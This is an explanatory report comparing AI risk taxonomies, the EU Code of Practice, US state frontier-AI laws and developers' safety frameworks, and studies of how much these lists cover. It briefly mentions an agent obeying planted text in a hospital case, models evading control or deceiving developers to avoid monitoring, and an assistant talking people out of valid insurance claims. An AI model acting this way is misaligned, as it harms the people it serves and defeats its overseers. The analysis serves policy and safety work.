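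A separate list gives 50 sources of risk, such as opaque AI networks, rapid operating speeds and unclear responsibility. Pairing each source with each category gives 650 combinations, but these leave out the steps that lead from the source to the harm. Some categories also don't fit a grouping by type of harm. "Irreversible change" describes how long a harm lasts, and "governance" covers failures of regulation and oversight, which could also be a source of the other harms. Uuk and colleagues recorded the risks described in the literature without judging how plausible they are, so a category's inclusion is not evidence that the risk is serious.

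Their title uses "systemic" in the sense of the EU AI Act, which defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Such a risk can spread at scale and has a significant effect on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, rights or society as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word for risks that result from widespread deployment across society, and notes the difference in a footnote. In finance, the term usually refers to the collapse of a whole financial system through connected failures.

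The two definitions of systemic risk can put the same threat in different groups. A terrorist's use of a leading model to design a pathogen counts as malicious use under the Safety Report's scheme, but could be a systemic risk under EU law. If a thousand firms replace their junior staff with modest AI tools, the harm fits the Safety Report's definition of systemic risk well. It might not fit the EU's, because it doesn't depend on the capabilities of the most advanced models.

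Even within one series of reports, a group can keep its name while its contents change. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed six systemic risks, covering the labour market, the global divide in AI research and development, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. The next year's report kept only the labour market and added human autonomy. It had a narrower scope, "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and was meant to complement work on broader concerns by bodies such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Readers who compared only the tables of contents might mistake this change in scope for evidence that the environmental risks had gone away.

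The most detailed of these schemes is the domain taxonomy in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the collection of published lists assembled at MIT. The taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them |
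| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
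| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

### Why the MIT team needed two taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and found two kinds of entry in the published lists. Some lists described how, when or why a risk might arise, while others described the hazards and harms themselves, with little about their causes. A list that puts "rushed release" next to "mass unemployment" makes them look like alternatives, although the first could help cause the second. The same word could also refer to different problems. In one document "privacy" might mean a model leaking its training data, and in another, freedom from government surveillance.

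The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a forerunner of the Safety Reports, was an earlier attempt to keep causes apart. It distinguishes risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that contribute to several risks. Slattery and colleagues went further and classified their entries twice, by cause and by domain.

To build each taxonomy, they took an existing one, tried to sort the collected risks with it, and revised it until the relevant risks fitted. The domain taxonomy began as a list of six areas of risk from language models. The causal taxonomy began as a 2016 scheme by Yampolskiy, which sorted dangerous AI by when and how it became dangerous. The finished version has three variables:

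- Entity, which is human, AI or other.
- Intent, which is intentional, unintentional or other.
- Timing, which is before deployment, after deployment or other.

An entry about criminals using a chatbot to write scam emails would be classified as human, intentional and after deployment, in the domain of malicious actors and misuse.

Even so, the domains still include some causes, such as competitive dynamics, governance failure and lack of transparency, which can each contribute to many harms without being the final harm. "Dangerous capabilities", as described, may cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or technical failure, so the subdomain is a starting point for several pathways. Some domains also depend on intent. A convincing false story belongs under misinformation if a system produced it by accident, and under malicious actors if someone spread it on purpose, though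 its readers end up with the same false belief.

The coding rules also hide which harms a human and an AI cause together. Coders mark a risk "other" if it fits several levels of a causal variable or if the source does not specify a level. About 21% of the coded risks have "other" as their entity, and a reader cannot tell from the label alone which reason applies. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks arise from interactions between people and AI systems, and that dividing risks between the two is a simplification.

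Domains follow the opposite rule, with a risk that spans several going into the one that seems most relevant. Counting a domain's entries therefore misses threats that involve it but are labeled under another. One reviewer coded each risk, with team discussion where needed, and nobody has yet formally tested whether people outside the project would sort new risks the same way.

The causal taxonomy also has no variable for the number of actors. The flash crash and a single chatbot giving one patient the wrong dose would probably both count as caused by AI, unintentional and after deployment. Critch and Russell had criticised Yampolskiy's scheme for a related problem, its assumption that an AI system's creators shared one intention, which may not hold when many systems with different objectives interact.

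### Describing a threat along several dimensions

Chin argues that fixed categories suit AI poorly because the technology keeps changing, and proposes describing each risk along seven dimensions. There is a precedent in psychiatry, where some diagnosticians combine categories of illness with dimensions that describe a patient's condition. The scheme covers six catastrophic risks: CBRN, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk.

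| Dimension | Possible values | Value for CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Intentional |
| Competency | The system succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Succeeds |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Humans |
| Polarity | One agent or several | One |
| Linearity | A direct chain, or one with feedback and cascades | Direct |
| Reach | Mostly people involved in the activity, or outsiders too | People involved |
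| Order | A first effect, or a consequence of an earlier one | First effect |

The values suggest safeguards: checking customers' identities for intentional harm, mapping interactions for harm from several agents, and using a method such as STPA for feedback. Where a dimension does not matter much to a risk, Chin can mark it "variable" instead of choosing a value. The dimensions would separate the flash crash from the wrong dose, which differ in polarity and linearity.

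The values still depend on judgement. Chin gives CBRN risk an "internalized" reach, meaning that the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved in the chain of activity. This seems inconsistent with a biological attack, whose victims could be strangers on another continent. The profile also omits the domain, so an attack on a reservoir and an attack on a bank could share one of the 192 profiles that the table's values allow, even though they would need different experts and defences.

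### The hospital case in four schemes

Sorting the hospital case shows how much depends on details of the definitions.

| Scheme | Where the case falls | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, because of the outsider, and malfunction, because the agent obeyed planted text | The contractor's decision |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse if the outsider counts as a user; otherwise a mistake, or misalignment if training made the agent obey any text it reads | The contractor's decision |
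| Critch and Russell | None, if one hospital is too small to count as societal-scale; criminal weaponisation or diffusion of responsibility if the attack hits many | The agent's weakness |
| Slattery and colleagues | By cause, other, other and after deployment; by domain, a choice between security weaknesses, cyberattacks and lack of robustness | Which person did what, and the domains not chosen |

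The uncertainty about where the hospital case fits in Shah and colleagues' scheme matters because their paper covers misuse and misalignment but sets mistakes aside. The classification therefore determines whether the case is in scope. It also affects which safeguard a team considers first. For misuse, they discuss restricting which users can reach a dangerous capability. For misalignment, they treat the AI system as an untrusted insider and limit what it can reach. The hospital needed limits on the agent, and a team that had filed the case under misuse might have spent its time checking users.

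They sensibly recommend handling such mixtures by applying the safeguards from every area involved. This works if the assessor notices that the case is a mixture. A report labeled only "cyberattack" does not show that the contractor's shortcut mattered, and the hospital's security staff might respond by blocking the outsider's address.

The labels also omit the patient and the hospital's preparations for working without computers, which may determine whether she reaches treatment in time.

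### What each rule loses

Grouping threats by intent is useful because attackers adapt to defences, while accidents do not, so defences against the two need different tests. The weakness is that a person with bad intentions is easier to picture than a process without any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has four topics under malicious use and two in each of its other groups, and Critch and Russell put all harm from diffused responsibility into one type. If an assessor gives each heading equal time, harms without a culprit get a small share of it, however many there are.

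An assessor who starts by asking who might want to cause harm would miss firms that automate their junior jobs. One who starts with unintentional harms would find these firms grouped with software bugs and biased lending, where the usual remedy is to correct the system. But the firms' systems work, so a remedy would have to change how the trade trains people.

Sorting by domain can hide pathways that cross from one domain to another. In the earlier flood example, telephone fraud led people to distrust a genuine warning call. A coder using the MIT taxonomy would probably classify this under fraud and scams, because the pathway starts there. "Loss of a shared reality" would describe part of the middle, and no subdomain covers emergency warnings. If separate teams assessed fraud and infrastructure, the fraud team could finish after counting the stolen money, and the infrastructure team could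 finish after checking that the warning system placed its calls. Neither team would have a reason to ask whether people still believed the calls.

The repository does not record interactions between risks, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. Allowing several domains per entry would help, since both teams would then see the case. But a threat with four labels would then be counted four times, making the counts harder to compare.

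Grouping threat models by outcome hides when someone could have intervened. A long power cut might result from sabotage, from an AI agent managing the grid that overloads a line needing maintenance, or from thousands of AI systems switching on equipment at once because electricity has become cheap. Better login checks might stop the saboteur weeks before the attack. Maintenance records that the agent can read could prevent the overload, and rules that stagger demand could prevent the surge. An entry labelled only "power cut" directs attention mainly to the last stage, when the remaining options are generators and repairs.

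The timing variable in the causal taxonomy recovers little of this. About 62% of the coded risks fall after deployment, a label that covers both a user's first question and a change in the labour market ten years later. Slattery and colleagues note that developers now retrain and update models repeatedly, which blurs even the line between before and after deployment.

Chin therefore pairs the seven dimensions with a step-by-step pathway for each risk. In the hospital case, the pathway would include the contractor's request for full access. Requiring a second person to approve such requests might have kept the agent away from the patient records.

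## What do laws, codes and developers require to be covered?

The lists that developers must follow are much shorter than the MIT taxonomy, which has 24 subdomains. The European Union's Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess. California, New York and Illinois share a legal definition of catastrophic risk with three branches. Developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks they assess in their most capable models and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Most name two to five risks. Companies revise these frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version.

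| List | Threat models named | Severity threshold | Stage of the model's life | Duty to look for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | No figure; developers set their own risk tiers | Development until the model leaves the market | Yes, under five broad headings |
| California SB 53 (in effect since January 2026) | Expert help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without human oversight; a model evading control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Development, storage, internal use and release | None |
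| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As California | As California, but lost share value does not count | As California | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | As California | As California | As California | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025; rewrite announced) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Release, and development for the most dangerous capabilities | Company's choice |
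| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; high-stakes sabotage by AI; automated research | Catastrophic harm, no single figure | Internal use and release | Company's choice |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Severe harm, no single figure | Release and some internal use | Company's choice |
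| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Catastrophic harm, no single figure | Development and release | Company's choice |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use; loss of control | Limits on test scores | Mainly release | Company's choice |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025) | Misuse; loss of control; accidents; systemic risks | "Red lines" and "yellow lines" | Development and release | Developer's choice |

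### Four risks in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models that the Act classes as having systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text.

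Signatories must assess four risks, whatever else they find:

- CBRN: a model helps to bring about a CBRN attack or accident, for example by making a weapon much easier to design or obtain.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks possible, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: a model helps someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

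This wording settles some cases that the labels alone would leave unclear. The CBRN category includes accidents, so it could cover a careless student who releases a toxin on a model's advice, not only a terrorist. Loss of control begins before any damage occurs, so it is a hazard rather than a harm. Manipulation has to be strategic, so the definition excludes a model that misleads readers by mistake.

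For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, models how the risk could arise, tests the AI model and estimates the risk. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios in an appropriate amount of detail, which gives developers a lot of freedom. One company could report that it had covered cyber offence after examining a single scenario of an attack on a power grid, and another after examining a dozen scenarios with different targets.

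### The search for other risks

A signatory must also list other risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, damage to the environment, concentration of power and harm to non-human welfare. In doing so, the signatory must take into account serious incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The AI Office can therefore alert developers to a new threat without a change to the Code.

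The developer then decides which of the risks on its list are systemic. The Code gives three essential characteristics, taken from the Act's definition: a link to the most advanced capabilities, a significant impact on the EU market, and the potential to spread at scale. It also gives six contributing characteristics, including speed, irreversibility and the potential to set off other risks.

Suppose a developer is assessing whether its new model could harm public mental health because lonely people come to depend on it. Millions of people might use the model, and dozens of companies might build companion apps with it, so the harm could be widespread. But if cheaper models from two years ago can keep lonely people talking just as well, the developer could conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities and leave it out of the assessment. A regulator could argue that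 the new model makes dependence much more likely, but the developer is best placed to collect the evidence needed to settle the dispute.

The Code gives better guidance on where to look for risks. It lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies in a model's behaviour, and 13 features of its tools, release or surroundings. Those features include the number of people who use the model, its interactions with other AI systems, and the vulnerability of the social or ecological environment it could affect. A developer who worked through all 37 sources would examine much of what Wisakanto and colleagues call the outer surface, and the five headings would direct the developer's attention to the inner surface. However, the three essential characteristics then exclude many of the pathways between the two surfaces.

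Earlier drafts gave fundamental rights more weight by listing large-scale discrimination among the core risks. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that even unchanged passages might later be revised. The third draft moved discrimination to a secondary list, and the final Code did not restore it to the core list. Developers still have to consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks, and the definition of manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics such as religion or disability. But developers would once have had to assess discrimination in every covered model, and they can now consider it briefly and decide that it isn't a systemic risk.

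### When the EU assessment happens

Signatories carry out a full assessment at least before they put a model on the market. They also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training or when more users gain access, and monitor the model until they withdraw it. At least once a year, they review whether their framework is still adequate. This should catch some harms that appear only after other companies have built the model into their products, one of the open problems Ziosi and colleagues identify.

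The chapter covers models rather than the systems that other companies build from them. But developers have to consider what software and computing power others are likely to combine with the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. In the earlier health insurer example, the developer could foresee that the insurer would connect the model to its claims system. It would have much less reason to expect the insurer to reward the assistant for closing cases, which is how the harm began.

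The Code also requires less work for a model that is "similarly safe" to an existing one. A developer can use this provision for a given risk only if it foresees no materially different scenario, the model scores no higher on quick capability tests, and the developer knows of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially. This saves developers from repeating work on minor updates, but it depends on their having thought carefully about scenarios, since two models with the same scores can pose different risks if only one of them has access to a bank's payment system.

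### The definition shared by three American states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, has the full definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

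- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human oversight, and the act is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two and says both the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's presumption threshold, and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

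The casualty threshold changed as the bills went through. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 53 that set it at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that New York's law originally covered "critical harm", with a threshold of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final figure of 50 seems to be a political compromise rather than a figure derived from a model of the risk. Because the threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, an explosion that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody could meet it.

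### What the state definition leaves out

Whether a cyberattack is covered can depend on how a definition is worded. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find a flaw in the software that runs a city's water supply and to write code that exploits it. A gang member checks the code and launches the attack, and 60 people die. This case easily fits the EU's definition of cyber offence. It seems to fall outside the state definition, because a person oversaw the attack, nobody built a CBRN weapon, and the model did what its user wanted. The deaths would probably count under the state definition if the gang had told the model to choose the target and attack by itself.

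The state definition covers manipulation only where a model, acting without human oversight, commits theft by deceiving people. The loss also has to come from a single incident. If a model deceived 3,000 businesses and each lost $400,000, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether this was one incident or 3,000, because the statute does not define "incident". A harm that builds up over ten years through ordinary use would be unlikely to qualify.

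The laws also let a developer exclude risk from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a combination of software to which its model did not materially contribute. New York's law adds that a loss in the value of shares is not property damage. If a frontier model caused a flash crash like the one in 2010, the fall in share prices alone would not make the crash catastrophic under that law, even if the losses exceeded $1 trillion.

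The laws are broader about when a risk can arise. They cover developing and storing a model as well as releasing it, so they apply even to a model that a company uses only internally. In California, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Internal use matters because some companies give a model wide access to their own computers for weeks or months before customers see it.

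The duty to report incidents is also broader than the definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must report a loss of control that injures even one person. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Regulators may therefore learn about events too small to have counted in the developer's risk assessment.

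### How the state laws turn a definition into a list

None of the three laws prescribes a set of tests. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must then follow that framework. They must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, so a standard with a longer list of risks could influence what they examine. But none of the laws requires them to assess risks outside its own definition of catastrophic risk.

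A framework becomes enforceable once a company has published it. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and violations include a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their list of threat models short, because each one they add creates commitments they could later break.

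The states differ in how easily their lists of covered risks could grow. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The statute requires no such review of the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the risks it covers. New York's new oversight office can use its annual reports to recommend changes to any part of the state's law.

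The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the final law, requires large developers to publish a framework from January 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised without having to assess whether those were the right tests.

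### What developers put on their own lists

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. It also has research categories, such as autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, which OpenAI studies but has not set such thresholds for. The revision removed persuasion from the tracked categories, and OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its usage policies instead.

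This list may soon change. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The announcement followed an intrusion by one of OpenAI's unreleased models and a finding that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI also made monitoring mandatory for its more capable models during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This extends its precautions to an earlier stage of a model's life, whether or not the categories change. It is unclear whether OpenAI had published the new text by early October.

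Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones because each would benefit different people. A model that explains an established method could help someone with basic training, while help with a new pathogen would matter more to a well-funded team of experts. The policy also covers AI systems that have the opportunity to commit high-stakes sabotage and those that automate research and development.

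Google DeepMind identifies pathways to severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in them. In its September 2025 framework, it added harmful manipulation to a list that already covered CBRN, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and extended its approach to models that might resist human control. In its 2025 framework, Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and works backward to the scenarios that could produce them. xAI divides its framework into malicious use and loss of control.

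A company may have to assess risks that its own framework leaves out. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in its framework, but it signed the EU Code in 2025 and so has to assess harmful manipulation in Europe. xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, but it still has the same duties under the AI Act and has to find another way to show that it meets them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include most of the large American developers, has focused on CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. These closely match the companies' own lists, but the same companies fund the Forum, so the match is weak evidence that these are the right domains.

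The Chinese framework in the table, from a state-backed laboratory and a Beijing AI safety consultancy, is broader. Besides misuse and loss of control, it includes accidents, such as an AI system making a serious error in critical infrastructure, and systemic risks from widespread use, such as disruption to employment. A framework written for developers can therefore name these areas, though testing for them is much harder. The framework's specific red lines mostly concern misuse and loss of control.

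### The criteria that keep lists short

OpenAI has published the clearest set of criteria for choosing categories. Its 2025 framework requires a risk to be:

- plausible, with an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm;
- measurable, so that the company can test how close a model is to the threshold;
- severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
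- "net new", meaning that people could not have caused the same outcome at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that nobody could correct the harm once it had begun.

Meta had published a similar set two months earlier, without the requirement that a risk be measurable. A biological attack passes all five tests if a model gives real help to people who could not otherwise carry it out. The loss of junior jobs across a thousand firms would probably fail most of them, because it happens slowly, governments might be able to reverse it, and no test of a single model would show how close it was.

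The severity thresholds differ greatly. If a model's help with a chemical weapon led to 300 deaths, the event would be catastrophic under California's law but below OpenAI's figure for severe harm. California's financial threshold is also at least a hundred times lower than OpenAI's. A developer subject to both has to assess the smaller events too. The word "catastrophic" in a safety report is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whose threshold the report applies.

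All three kinds of list include a test of whether a risk is new, but their baselines differ. California compares what a model provides with what the public can already find elsewhere. Under the EU Code, the test is whether a risk is specific to the most advanced models. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Suppose a new model can combine forty published papers into working instructions for a toxin, and last year's models could do the same. OpenAI would still treat the risk as new. A developer in Europe might argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, but would have to assess it anyway because CBRN is one of the Code's four mandatory risks. In California, the answer would depend on whether forty separate papers are "substantially similar" to a single set of instructions.

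OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline helps assessors see the total increase since then, which they may miss if they compare each model only with the one before and every step looks small. But each year, assessors learn less from a 2021 baseline about what a particular release would add.

The lists also require a causal link to the developer's own model. California's law requires a material contribution, and the EU Code covers risks "stemming from the model". Meta used a stricter test, asking whether its model would uniquely enable a scenario. If four developers' models gave a terrorist the same help, none would meet that test. Each developer could truthfully report that withholding its own model would make no difference, even though the four models together made the attack much easier.

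### The case for a short list

Defenders of short lists argue that assessment should be proportionate to the risk. Developers have limited time before a release and few staff who understand both AI and a field such as virology. If they spread their effort over 24 subdomains, they might miss the one irreversible harm. The EU Code makes proportionality one of its principles and ties the depth of scrutiny to the size of the risk. Wisakanto and colleagues take the opposite view and prefer breadth. The case for a short list is most persuasive where a mistake could kill thousands of people.

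They also argue that rules for advanced AI should deal with what is special about it. The chairs who drafted the EU chapter want its duties to apply only to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities. California's legislature similarly said it wanted its law to provide warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. Other laws already deal with discrimination, privacy and consumer fraud, and the Code describes itself as one part of this wider body of law. For example, a bank that uses a biased lending model has to answer to banking regulators, whether or not the model's developer tested for bias.

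A third reason is that developers and regulators can only do so much. A developer can make a model refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen, but it cannot redesign how a profession trains its junior staff. The chairs support a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, who would have to judge the work of some of the richest companies in the world. A regulator of that size can check four well-defined risks more thoroughly than forty vague ones, and a company can more easily challenge a penalty if the rule is unclear.

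These are good reasons to limit what a single developer must test before each release. They are weaker reasons to treat the results as showing whether a model is safe for society, because they depend on someone else examining the remaining risks, and sometimes nobody does. For example, if an assistant talks sick people into abandoning valid insurance claims, an insurance regulator could act. But the regulator would probably rely on complaints, and people who believe their claims were invalid have no reason to complain.

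## How much do current documents and assessment methods cover?

Defenders of short lists rely on someone else to examine the risks a developer leaves out. Several research groups have tried to check whether anyone does by taking a list of threats and counting how many a set of documents, tests or insurance policies covers. Most of the results are low, and they are hard to compare because each group chose its own list and its own rule for when a threat counts as covered.

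### Published lists and laws

The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, released in 2024, listed more than 700 risks in 23 subdomains, drawn from a review of over 17,000 records, according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers 'critical' knowledge gaps in AI governance*. The documents that supplied those risks mentioned, on average, only 34% of the subdomains, or about eight. The most thorough document mentioned 70%, or 16, so an assessor who relied on it alone would have missed seven subdomains that other documents included.

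Specialisation probably explains part of the low average, since a paper on privacy has little need to cover job losses or biological weapons. The average is therefore not evidence of careless work, but it does show that copying one list is a poor way to survey the threat surface.

The repository has grown since then. Slattery and colleagues count 1,725 risks from 74 documents in the 2026 version, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* now sorts them into 24 subdomains. The average of about 23 risks per document doesn't measure coverage, since a document could list 23 kinds of bias and nothing else. Adding a subdomain can also lower a document's score. A document that named eight of 23 subdomains scored 35%, and it would score 33% if the only change were a new subdomain it doesn't mention. Anyone who quotes the 34% today should say that it refers to the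 2024 list.

MIT's researchers have since applied the same taxonomy to laws, standards and other official documents, working with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which runs the AGORA database. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a 2025 pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on more than 950 documents. The April 2026 update covers more than 1,000 (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

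A language model reads each document and scores it from 1 to 3 on each subdomain. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which reuses these scores, explains that good coverage requires clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description. This rule is stricter than counting mentions, so a bill that mentioned "privacy, bias and job losses" only in its preamble should not get the top score for any of the three.

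An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* ranks the subdomains by the number of documents that cover them. Security weaknesses in AI systems, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency rank near the top. AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort and the concentration of power rank near the bottom. "Governance failure" also ranked high, but the researchers disregard that result because the language model interpreted the label poorly. One of the lowest entries pairs the name "environmental harm" with the number of a different subdomain, so it is unclear which of the two has so little coverage.

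The researchers warn that the language model tends to overstate coverage when documents contain governance-related language. If so, the bottom of the ranking is probably more reliable than the top, since those subdomains scored low despite this bias. The pilot compared the model with human reviewers on only six documents, and a systematic validation is still under way.

The choice of documents matters as much as the scoring. Most come from the United States, many are proposals that may never become law, and AGORA includes only documents that deal with AI directly. A general law against unfair dismissal protects a worker whether a manager or software selected her, but it would not appear on the map. A government therefore cannot tell from the count alone whether a gap on the map is a real gap or one that older law already fills.

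### What developers promise and what they test

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. One group of criteria covers risk identification, which means classifying known risks, looking for unknown ones and modelling how each could lead to harm. The median company scored 16% on this group. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 47%.

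Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. The criterion covers methods such as open-ended red teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour without a fixed list of harms. The frameworks mostly cover categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN and cyberattacks. They also rely on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell afterwards whether a company has kept its commitments.

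These scores don't measure the share of threats a framework covers. A framework could include a risk from each of the 24 MIT subdomains and still score lower because it has no procedure for finding risks outside them. Stelling and colleagues also score a company's written commitments, and they check whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company that runs open-ended tests without publicly committing to them gets no credit for them. Signatories of the EU Code have to look for other risks, so some may now do so under their agreement with the European regulator without changing their public framework.

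The study's scores also call for some caution. Its criteria adapt practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, following an earlier proposal for managing AI risk that three of the study's six authors co-wrote. The scores therefore partly measure how closely companies follow one school of thought about risk management, though this doesn't make them wrong. They also go out of date quickly. Anthropic, which had the highest overall score at 34%, published a new version of its policy two months after the study.

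A framework describes what a company intends to do. Researchers can see what developers test in practice by looking at benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the usual benchmarks match the EU Code. It selected five benchmarks from the public documents of five large developers and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Together the six contain 194,955 questions.

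The next step was to label each question with the capabilities and behavioural tendencies it tests, using categories from the Code. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and a Google language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the full set. The model agreed well with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Prandi and colleagues then decided which labels belong to each of the Code's four mandatory risks, because the Code doesn't include this mapping.

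| Risk in the EU Code | Share of questions reported | Questions counted | Questions on the most relevant capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 171,846 | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 1.7% | 3,396 | 17 on CBRN |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 1,595 | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 844 | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

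The last column shows that the benchmarks neglect all four risks, including manipulation if we count only the questions on manipulation, persuasion and deception. There are 642 of these, a share of about 0.3%. Manipulation's total is far larger than those of the other risks because it also includes 104,640 questions on hallucination (a model stating false things as fact) and 56,249 on bias. Most of the hallucination questions come from a collection of school and professional exams, where any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. The Code's definition of manipulation excludes such mistakes.

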